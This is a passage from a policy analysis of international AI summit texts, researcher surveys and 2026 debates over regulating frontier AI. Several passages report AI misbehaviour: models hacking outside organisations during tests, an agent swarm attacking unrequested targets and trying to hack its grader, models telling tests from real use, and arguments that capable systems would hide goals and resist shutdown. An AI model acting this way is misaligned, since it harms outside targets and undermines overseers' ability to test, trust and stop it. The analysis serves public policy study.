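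Governments in the Global Majority wanted access to AI, and they were far better represented among the endorsers in New Delhi. This explains the new material on computing power, skills and shared tools, but not why later hosts removed material on risk. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and the Philippines had all endorsed the Seoul ministers' statement, which included passages on biological weapons and models that evade control.

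Most plausibly, the French government broadened the subject for its own reasons, and the Indian government then wrote something that very many governments could accept. Companies may have encouraged both, but the texts can be explained without assuming that they did.

### A correction or a loss?

There is a good case that the wider agenda corrected a mistake. Only 28 countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and a handful of those build frontier models. For most other governments, the pressing problem is that their schools, hospitals and small firms can't get or afford useful AI. They could reasonably ask why an international summit should focus on the hypothetical dangers of systems they had no part in building. The New Delhi declaration, which deals with what those countries lack, has more than three times as many endorsers as the Bletchley Declaration.

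Defenders of the change can add that the earlier work had produced results. Von der Leyen took roughly this view in Paris, saying in the *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* that past summits had concentrated on "laying the groundwork for AI safety" and that this one "is focused on action". Government testing institutes and the international scientific report continued regardless of what the next host chose to discuss.

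After Paris, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others replied that there was no longer a regular meeting where heads of government and the leading developers dealt directly with severe risks. The UN's dialogue and scientific panel cover AI in general. Laws in Europe, California and New York reach many of the big developers, but they can't settle what governments should do together if a model crosses a dangerous threshold. The plan to agree on shared thresholds illustrates this loss, since it seems to have lapsed when the next host had other interests. Poorer countries would also suffer from an engineered pandemic, possibly more than rich ones.

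Both sides have a point, but the texts support the reply that hosts did not have to choose between priorities. The Seoul ministers' statement included detailed passages on safety, innovation and inclusivity. The correction in New Delhi was also only partial. It gave access and development the place their advocates wanted, but concerns about discrimination, surveillance and workers' rights got less attention than at Bletchley.

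### Records that could show who changed the wording

Comparing declarations and company commitments shows what changed and roughly when, but not who asked for a change or whether a missing sentence was ever in a draft. To find that out, researchers need drafts and other background documents, some of which exist.

The best records of how a summit statement was drafted come from the EU. The European Commission has to consult the member states because it endorses summit statements on the EU's behalf, and their officials keep records. The Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) shows that the Council authorised the Commission to negotiate on 2 December 2024. The Commission presented drafts of the Paris statement to national officials on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025 and invited written comments. It submitted a final version,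 revised to reflect their feedback, on 4 February, and the member states approved it unanimously two days later, according to the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025).

EU governments must have won any substantial changes at the earlier meetings, since the leaked draft of 30 January was almost final. Comparing the drafts of 14 and 21 January with the leaked one would show whether anyone deleted a passage on severe risks, and the written comments might show which government wanted it removed. These meetings also gave companies and campaigners another way to influence the text, since a firm that couldn't reach the French organisers could still lobby its own country's ministry.

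Meeting logs would help fill in the next step. If a minister met a company the week before the minister's officials asked for a deletion, the company is a plausible source of the request, though the officials may have wanted the deletion anyway. Entries in published logs tend to be only a few words long, such as "to discuss AI", which is too little to connect a meeting with a sentence in a draft. Lobbying disclosures can show how much a company spent and which officials or laws it targeted, but they may not cover a non-binding summit statement.

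The strongest evidence of influence would be a company's written comments on a draft, followed by a new draft that adopts its wording. Researchers could then check submissions from universities and rights groups the same way, and compare how often each side got what it asked for.

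## What surveys find about researchers inside and outside companies

Whether a summit text favours companies over independent researchers depends partly on how much the two groups' priorities already differed. Surveys suggest that researchers in universities and companies worry about much the same harms. They differ more over whether to trust companies and how soon AI might do the work of AI researchers.

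### The UCL survey

The largest survey comes from University College London (UCL) and is reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The team wanted to know whether public debate and technology companies' priorities represented AI researchers' opinions. They collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers in a popular online archive between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed a random sample of 99,516. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024.

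Of those invited, 7,595 started the survey and 5,318 finished it. The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started, but it analysed answers from only 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. People with strong views about AI may have been more willing to reply, and the team accepts that its respondents are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

About 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. The other 23% worked in industry or the public sector, so fewer than 1,000 came from companies. "Industry" here means any firm whose staff publish AI papers, so a researcher at a small medical software company counts the same as one at OpenAI. Company researchers who don't publish could not be invited. O'Donovan and colleagues expect company researchers to become harder to hear from, because companies are doing more of the research and have reasons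 to keep it secret.

Jack Stilgoe, one of the authors, had criticised Sunak's choice of guests for Bletchley. The paper argues that policymakers should spend less effort on speculative future risks and more on those the public already worries about. This is a reason to look at the survey answers separately from the authors' interpretation of them, but it doesn't make the data unreliable.

According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), 54% of the researchers surveyed saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% thought the two were roughly equal and 9% saw more risks. In an official British survey in 2023, 28% of the public saw more risks than benefits. Four in ten of the researchers opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29% were in favour.

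Two-thirds of respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects. A majority also thought that the technology industry had too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. This second finding is the survey's most direct evidence of a gap between companies and researchers, but it concerns research, not summits or regulation, and more than three-quarters of the sample worked outside companies. The team didn't measure companies' priorities, so the survey can't show how far they differ from the respondents'.

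O'Donovan and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. It asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most tasks, which several frontier companies openly aim to build. Of those surveyed, 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. Few people would oppose an acceptable balance, and a company chief executive might well have given the same answer, so this result is weak evidence that researchers disagree with the companies.

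*Visions, values, voices* (2025), the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's first report on its survey, found that the researchers surveyed wanted the public involved "downstream, not upstream", meaning more in how people use AI than in decisions about what to develop. Inviting more researchers to a summit may therefore do little to give the public a say in its agenda.

### What the 3% means

The survey's best-known result comes from the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three of them. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came sixteenth with 3.4%, or about 126 people.

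Few respondents put existential risk first, but the other 97% don't necessarily think it unlikely. A researcher who thinks there is a one in ten chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, but is certain that it already spreads false news, could reasonably name either as the main worry. Someone who names extinction may think it very unlikely but too terrible to ignore.

Questions about probability produce very different results. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites a survey of published AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, in which roughly 40% gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. O'Donovan and colleagues object that such questions treat researchers as forecasters and hide how uncertain and varied their views are. That is a fair criticism, but asking researchers for one worry also hides their second and third, so the same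 person could easily be counted in both the 40% and the 97%.

The percentages were much higher when the UCL team let researchers choose as many harms as they liked from a list. Tech Brew reports that 77% chose misinformation, 65% the use of personal data without consent and 59% cybercrime. In response to a different question, 9% of the same researchers expressed concern about misinformation.

The categories also split up related fears. Besides the 3.4% for existential risk, 4.0% of answers were about alignment and control (whether AI systems will do what people want), 2.0% about advanced AI, 1.6% about safety in general and 1.0% about humans losing power over their lives. Together these come to 12%, which is more than the largest single category, or slightly less than 12% if some answers fell into more than one category. But present harms also make up a larger share when combined, as almost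 25% of answers mentioned at least one of malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use.

Malicious use is a further complication because it could include using AI to build a biological weapon, one of the severe risks that governments discussed at Bletchley and Seoul. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few respondents described a specific misuse. The 3% therefore measures how many respondents were most worried about extinction or an AI takeover, not support for everything on Bletchley's agenda.

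Karanam also reports that the 3% was consistent between academia and industry. If so, only about 30 of the answers on existential risk came from outside universities, too few to detect a small difference. But the result is evidence against the idea that company researchers in general are far more or far less preoccupied with extinction than academics.

Respondents' beliefs about AGI seem to matter more than their employer. Of the 51% who thought AGI was inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed, and 2% worried most about hype, compared with 10%. But those who thought AGI was inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

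### Universities and companies compared

In the UCL survey, researchers in firms were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They were also slightly more likely to name hype or jobs as their main worry, and almost none named the environment. Researchers across sectors gave similar answers about whether most people understand the risks and whether computer scientists are best placed to understand them.

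AI companies have a financial interest in using other people's work as training data, so asking researchers about this practice is a good test of whether their views follow their employers' interests. Tech Brew's coverage in 2025 suggested that company researchers were more willing than academics to let firms train on anything publicly available, but O'Donovan and colleagues say in their 2026 paper that the answers did not vary significantly by sector. Among academics, 47% chose to require the creator's explicit permission, the option that would cost AI developers most, as did 43% of industry researchers.

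AI experts at universities and companies differ most in how much they trust companies. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) report in *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* that 60% of American AI experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The two groups held similar views of the government's ability to regulate.

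The gap has several possible explanations, which the survey can't distinguish. Company staff may know about precautions that outsiders can't see, or they may be reluctant to think badly of their employers. People who distrust the industry may also avoid working in it. Even inside companies, about two in five experts were unconvinced that the industry would behave responsibly.

The figures come from Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, which reports a survey of 1,013 experts between August and October 2024. The centre found the experts among authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences, some of which dealt with business, policy or ethics. It also surveyed 5,410 American adults. It weighted the public sample to match the population, but not the expert sample, since nobody knows the make-up of the whole profession.

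Most experts (56%) and about six in ten adults in the general public worried more that the US government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. Another 21% of experts were unsure, so fewer than a quarter mainly feared too much regulation. However, 53% of experts had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively. Both groups answered before the change of administration in Washington.

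Only 25% of the experts were very or extremely concerned about AI eliminating jobs, compared with 56% of adults. The two groups were much closer on inaccurate information (70% of experts and 66% of adults) and on bias (55% of each). Even if summit organisers invited more AI experts of any kind, they would still need unions or other workers' representatives to convey how worried people are about work.

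Field compared academics, industry professionals and AI safety researchers. He emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 replied. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows three of his averages alongside the results from the larger surveys.

| Question or statement | Universities | Companies | Source |
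|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies should train only on work they have explicit permission to use | 47% | 43% | O'Donovan and colleagues |
| Most worried about hype | 4% | 7% | O'Donovan and colleagues |
| Most worried about jobs | 7% | 9% | O'Donovan and colleagues |
| Most worried about the environment | 2% | 0% | O'Donovan and colleagues |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 39% | McClain and colleagues |
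| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.27 out of 5 | 3.57 out of 5 | Field |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.95 out of 5 | 3.71 out of 5 | Field |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.29 out of 5 | 1.86 out of 5 | Field |

In Field's survey, academics and industry professionals gave similar answers, though industry professionals were less inclined to call safety work a waste of time. Safety researchers gave distinctly different answers, averaging 1.57 on whether catastrophic risks are overstated and 4.71 on whether technical researchers should be concerned about them.

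The averages are based on only 14 industry professionals and seven safety researchers, most of whom came through a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. The term "safety researcher" also refers to a person's subject, and such people work both inside and outside companies. Still, the size of the gap suggests that which independent researchers a host invites could affect the discussion of severe risks more than how many it invites.

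Field thinks some scepticism about catastrophic risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research. Of his respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that an AI system would seek things such as its own survival because they help with almost any final goal. Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Causation could also run the other way, because people who already fear a catastrophe have more reason to read about how one might happen.

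### Specialists in AI risk

The UCL and Pew surveys both date from 2024. Tech Brew notes that the UCL team finished its survey before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and AI has advanced a lot since. More recent answers come from AI risk specialists.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Over three rounds, the panel estimated how likely each of 24 risks was to cause a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

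The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies added no new precautions. It put the chance at 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 12.8% for false information. Every estimate was lower when the panel assumed practical, cost-effective precautions, but five risks stayed above 10%, including environmental harm and unemployment and inequality.

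These estimates are alarming, but they don't show that researchers have become more worried since 2024. A loss of $100 billion is far less severe than human extinction. The panellists also all work on AI risk, some nominated themselves, and each estimated only the risks they knew about. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do. Many of the panellists are also listed as co-authors of the study, as is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who criticised the Paris summit for neglecting severe risks.

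The panel also chose their top three concerns from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, ahead of the concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Even specialists in AI risk did not agree on a single priority, and their leading concerns included both severe risks and present harms. They agreed more about who should act, and for nearly all the risks they gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. That fits poorly with the voluntary measures in the New Delhi declaration, though the panel wasn't asked to judge particular laws. The main results cover the whole panel, so they don't show whether its industry members agreed.

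O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked the narrower question of which technical research would do most to prevent severe harm. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 experts from academia, industry and civil society rated parts of a list of 105 research areas. They scored each area from 1 to 5 for importance and from 1 to 5 for how much progress $10 million could buy in two years. The researchers then multiplied the two averages to get a score out of 25.

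Research on predicting which abilities will emerge as models grow came first, with a score of 21.25. Tests of whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons came second, and tests for deception third. Six of the ten highest-scoring areas involved better tests for dangerous capabilities, the kind of work that governments and companies also backed at Bletchley and Seoul.

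The exact ranking is unreliable because most areas had only a few ratings. Three people rated the weapons tests, and if one of them had scored importance a single point lower, the area would have dropped from second place to fifth or lower. The list left out policy and social research, and the definition of importance required severe harm. Funders can use the survey to choose between technical projects, but it doesn't measure whether researchers want summits to put severe risks ahead of present harms.

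People who study foreign policy are worried about the companies' influence too. In a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, respondents named regulatory capture by AI laboratories as a top concern, and only 5% expected domestic institutions to keep up with AI (Brandt and Segal, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*). The respondents were making predictions about 2035 and mostly aren't AI researchers, so their answers show how widespread the suspicion of capture is but can't establish whether it is correct.

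### Researchers at frontier companies

Broad surveys of "industry" provide little information about frontier companies, the few that build the most capable models. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left one, nine were academics and the rest worked at other firms or non-profits. The interviews covered AI systems taking over AI research, and whether this could lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which each system builds a better one faster than before, eventually without human help.

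Twenty of the 25 interviewees called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewers had invited 182 people, many because they had worked or written on related subjects, and those who accepted were probably more interested in the question than most, so the result is not an estimate for the whole field.

Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their own work, whereas academics more often saw major obstacles. Most of those who had little concern about the risks were also academics. Company researchers said they regularly discussed the subject at work, with encouragement from their leaders. A doctoral student said that anyone who raised it in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

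Company researchers said they had watched the technology improve at close range and seen earlier objections fail. Sceptics replied that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they have to impress investors. Some people at the companies also thought that believers were more likely to leave academia for a frontier company, so working there may not have changed their minds.

In these interviews, the people most willing to take an extreme scenario seriously often worked for the companies that might cause it. This differs from the common picture of AI summits, in which independent scientists warn of disaster and companies play it down. A host who replaced company researchers with randomly selected professors could therefore get less discussion of severe risks.

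Participants were less divided over what governments should do. They disagreed about "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response if an AI system crosses them, but almost all favoured greater transparency. Suggestions included making companies report their progress in automating AI research. Half of the 20 people who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep systems that automate AI research for internal use, where outsiders would have little chance to see what they could do.

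People working for several kinds of employer had doubts about red lines. A researcher at a frontier company said that verifying compliance would be "a nightmare". A forecaster at a non-profit objected that the more precisely a government defines a limit, the less well it matches the danger it is meant to prevent. The thresholds that companies set after the Seoul summit, by contrast, were too vague.

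These researchers spoke anonymously and for themselves. Executives and policy staff decide what a company asks of governments, and they may want something different from what its scientists want. Pew found that 39% of experts in private companies lacked confidence in the industry, which suggests that such disagreements are common. It therefore matters whom a company sends to a summit. In Seoul, companies reportedly sent legal representatives in place of chief executives, so ministers may have heard the companies' positions but not their researchers' doubts.

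## What independent researchers and AI companies have asked for

People who worry about the same harms can want different laws. A government preparing a summit has to choose among demands such as licences for powerful models, tougher competition law and no new rules. The best-known independent researchers fall into three loose camps on these questions, and AI companies disagree among themselves almost as much.

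### Researchers who put severe risks first

Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, are among the best-known academics who put severe risks first. They argue that training rewards AI systems for scoring well, which a system can do while pursuing a goal slightly different from the one its developers had in mind. This is a nuisance in a weak system, but a very capable one would have reason to hide the difference and resist a shutdown, since it can't reach its goal once it is switched off. They also argue that companies racing one another will be tempted to release such systems before anyone knows how to check them.

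Bengio, Hinton, Russell and colleagues (2024) published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in *Science* the day before the Seoul summit. They estimated that only 1 to 3% of AI publications dealt with safety, and asked large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They also wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable models and to halt it if dangerous abilities appeared. The article gave priority to severe risks but also listed social injustice and pervasive surveillance among the dangers.

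Russell had given US senators a shorter list in July 2023, at a hearing where Bengio and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also testified. He wanted a kill switch for any system that broke into other computers or copied itself, and compulsory recalls of systems that broke the rules. He urged the senators to go further than the voluntary promises companies had made to the White House a few days earlier. By September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all admitted that their models had hacked outside organisations during supposedly controlled tests, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), and the White House again responded with voluntary promises.

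In October 2025, both men also signed a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public supports it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped write, is more cautious. It covers eight kinds of risk from general-purpose AI, including biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, scams, unreliable answers and effects on jobs. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. The experts also found that models were getting better at telling a test from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be.

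The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations because the governments behind it wanted a summary of the science. It comes closest when it describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may impose useless rules and those that wait for proof may act too late. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, has personally asked for much more, and campaigners who cite the report in support of a ban are actually relying on his views.

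### Researchers who put present harms and corporate power first

About a month before the New Delhi summit, the AI Now Institute wrote an essay introducing a series of interviews with critics of the industry. The institute argued that voluntary schemes "can create the illusion of progress" while companies carry on as before. It called for robust, enforceable regulation and criticised the promises made at Bletchley and Seoul for covering a narrow range of future risks and offering much less on labour, competition and children's safety.

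The institute bases these demands on an argument about who owns the technology. A few companies control the computing power and the largest models, so start-ups that build products on them still depend on those companies. As a warning, it cites India's open protocol for digital payments. The government promoted the protocol as a challenge to large technology companies, but Google Pay and Walmart-owned PhonePe now dominate it. The institute therefore distrusts summit promises of wider "access" to AI, because giving more people a chatbot can leave them just as dependent, while workers in poorer countries continue to label data and moderate content.

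The institute asked whether campaigners should attend AI summits, since they might achieve more by fighting national laws or a local data centre. It concluded, with reservations, that they should, because a summit's theme can give critics a chance to raise their concerns. For instance, Bletchley's focus on existential risk provoked a heated debate about existing harms.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, works more closely with regulators. Its *Safe before sale* (2023) used the US Food and Drug Administration as a model for regulating powerful AI. A drug company has to show at several stages that a medicine is safe enough before selling it, and the regulator keeps watching for side effects afterwards. A similar system for AI would put the burden of proof on developers. This is close to what Bengio and Russell want, although the institute is more concerned with what happens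 when a school or hospital uses a model.

Abeba Birhane, who counted the speakers at AI for Good, has focused on what AI researchers value and what audits achieve. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues read 100 highly cited papers and found that 15% connected the work to a need in society and 1% discussed its possible harms. In *AI auditing* (2024), Birhane, Steed and colleagues found that only some audits led to anyone being held to account. An audit requirement would satisfy her only if somebody had to act on the findings.

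### Researchers who see AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the premise that AI is heading for superintelligence that people can't control. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare it with electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric power because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. They argue that adoption is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, which leaves time to adapt.

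They also think many safety measures are applied in the wrong place. Nothing in a request for a marketing email shows whether the sender will use it for fraud, so email filters and browsers are better places to stop the fraud than the model. They call this approach "resilience" and prefer it to "nonproliferation", which means limiting who can have powerful models. They argue that nonproliferation would concentrate power in a few companies and leave everyone exposed if one of them failed. They instead ask for incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, research funding and enough expertise in government to notice when things go wrong.

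The hacking incidents of 2026 are a problem for this view, because slow adoption by hospitals and banks offers no protection from a model that attacks outsiders while its developer is still testing it. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend ordinary security measures, such as giving a system no more access than it needs, and better use of these might have prevented some of the attacks. But this answers the objection only as long as such measures can also contain the next model, which Bengio and Russell doubt.

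These camps disagree less about policy than about forecasts. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an article for the magazine *Asterisk* with several people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Both groups agreed that governments should require more transparency and watch for AI systems that rapidly improve themselves in secret.

### What companies wanted before September 2026

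In 2025 the European Union offered companies a code of practice they could follow to comply with its law on general-purpose AI. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, though Google warned that European rules could slow development. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the law.

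OpenAI's position on regulation has changed more than most companies'. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. Two years later, he told senators that a European-style advance approval system would be "disastrous". In its March 2025 proposals for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, OpenAI asked for federal protection from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the government.

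In January 2026, Amodei still thought transparency laws, which make companies publish what they do about safety, were the right place to start (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By June, he was arguing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency laws and export controls on chips were no longer enough.

At a technology fair in Paris in June 2025, Jensen Huang of Nvidia said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI and argued that developers should work in the open if they want AI to be safe. In January 2026 he said on a podcast that executives who ask governments for more regulation have conflicting interests. Many campaigners make the same accusation of capture, but Huang used it to argue for fewer rules. Nvidia has its own interests too, since developers would buy its chips more slowly if governments limited AI development.

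In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let US officials examine new models before release for risks such as cyberattacks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

### The September calls to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September for slower progress in what AI models can do, and gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet.

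He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of its own staff, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance. Some of this would need government help, because competition law restricts deals between rivals.
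3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Amodei also explained why he had not supported the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, which Bengio and Russell signed. He thought models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, so the extra time would have been wasted. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He was not asking anyone to stop training models, but he thought an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

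Altman posted that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks, Kunal Gupta reported in *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call* (2026). He promised to match the commitment on evaluators, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026). He also accepted that focusing more on safety would have a cost, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026).

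In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) asked why anyone should let the industry police itself. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit on the pace of development is easiest for the leading company to accept. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not require developers to give up their commercial advantage, which suggests he expected the leading companies to stay ahead.

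Actions that cost a company money are better evidence of its sincerity than essays. *The AI industry's contradictions take center stage in Washington, Silicon Valley* (Curi and Fried, 2026) reported that OpenAI scrapped the release of one new model over safety concerns. The same week, OpenAI promoted more than 20 product launches at its developer conference. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), while Altman was speaking there, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

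### The White House Accord

President Trump did not want to slow AI development, and had told the UN General Assembly that he would not "stifle growth" of something bigger than the industrial revolution, according to Open Magazine's *Trump to Meet AI Leaders as Amodei, Altman Call for Slower Development*. On 29 September he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for AI.

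The Accord is under 400 words. The companies promised strong internal controls on cyber, biological and chemical threats, and promised to keep their models from hacking other systems. Internal teams and an outside auditor or evaluator are to check that the companies keep these promises, and a committee of independent board members is to oversee the checks. Companies face no penalty for breaking a promise, though according to the last paragraph, governments may one day turn the steps into law. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Musk described the arrangement as companies "grading each other's homework", New Vision reported.

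Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came up with the idea for the Trump AI accord after talking to the Speaker of the House of Representatives at a state dinner, and he circulated a draft before the signing. Huang and administration officials helped shape the text, and Huang gathered support for it. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) attributes this account to separate reports by Semafor and Politico, which between them spoke to several people familiar with the events. Meta declined to comment to Politico. Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch but did not sign.

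This case offers better evidence than any AI summit of a company drafting a text that a government then endorsed. It fits the careful version of the capture argument, since the text covers severe risks but keeps the remedies voluntary. It doesn't prove that Zuckerberg talked Trump out of anything stricter, because Trump and his allies already thought that a worried industry should regulate itself.

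The Accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Take on an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how and when it will introduce technical safeguards |
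| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards of its own for those safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to bring independent board members together to check that it is complying |

A company can meet the second deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, because there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The promise about the board committee is only to "aim" for a meeting. Still, these dates are easier to check than most of what companies promised in Seoul.

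Other governments had asked for something stricter the week before. On 21 September, a group of over 20 governments, including Germany's and Canada's, called for compulsory testing and outside review of the strongest models, New Vision reported. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France did not sign, although Britain and France had both hosted AI summits.

### How to define a limit

In November, Amodei moved from voluntary steps to legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and limits on the overall pace of frontier development. He still rejected a pause as unworkable and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

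Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different plan on 30 November, in which companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The two said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. The Next Web described the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

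Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested defining a limit in terms of perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. To calculate it, researchers take the probability the model gave to each actual next word, average the negative logarithms of those probabilities, and raise e to the result. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better predictions, and a model's perplexity during basic training has tended to fall as its other abilities grow.

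Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a perplexity limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Such training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its model became more dangerous.

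Kaplan's objection is serious, but so far it leaves the industry agreeing that a limit is needed, with no agreed way to tell when a company has reached it. The thresholds that companies set after Seoul had the same weakness. Independent researchers could help choose the measure, because a company has an obvious interest in choosing one that puts its own models below the limit.

### The positions compared

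The table summarises what each camp has asked for. The company column gives the range, since no single position covers them all.

| Issue | Bengio and Russell | AI Now, Ada Lovelace Institute and Birhane | Narayanan and Kapoor | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risks | The first priority | Too dominant at early summits | Real, but best handled by resilience | Anthropic and OpenAI warn loudly; Nvidia objects to the warnings |
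| Present harms | Serious, but second | The first priority, with workers and children prominent | A main concern, along with inequality | Mostly absent from the Accord |
| Binding or voluntary | Licences, liability and power to halt development | Enforceable rules, with the burden of proof on developers | Reporting and transparency duties, few restrictions on models | From Anthropic's five-part law to the voluntary Accord |
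| Testing and audits | Safety shown before development goes ahead | Independent audits that lead to action | Protection for outside researchers, incident reports | Embedded evaluators, hired auditors or government tests |
| Pace | Slow down; no superintelligence without scientific and public agreement | Challenge growth at any cost, including data centres | Slow adoption already gives time | Anthropic and OpenAI want pacing; the Accord sets no limit |
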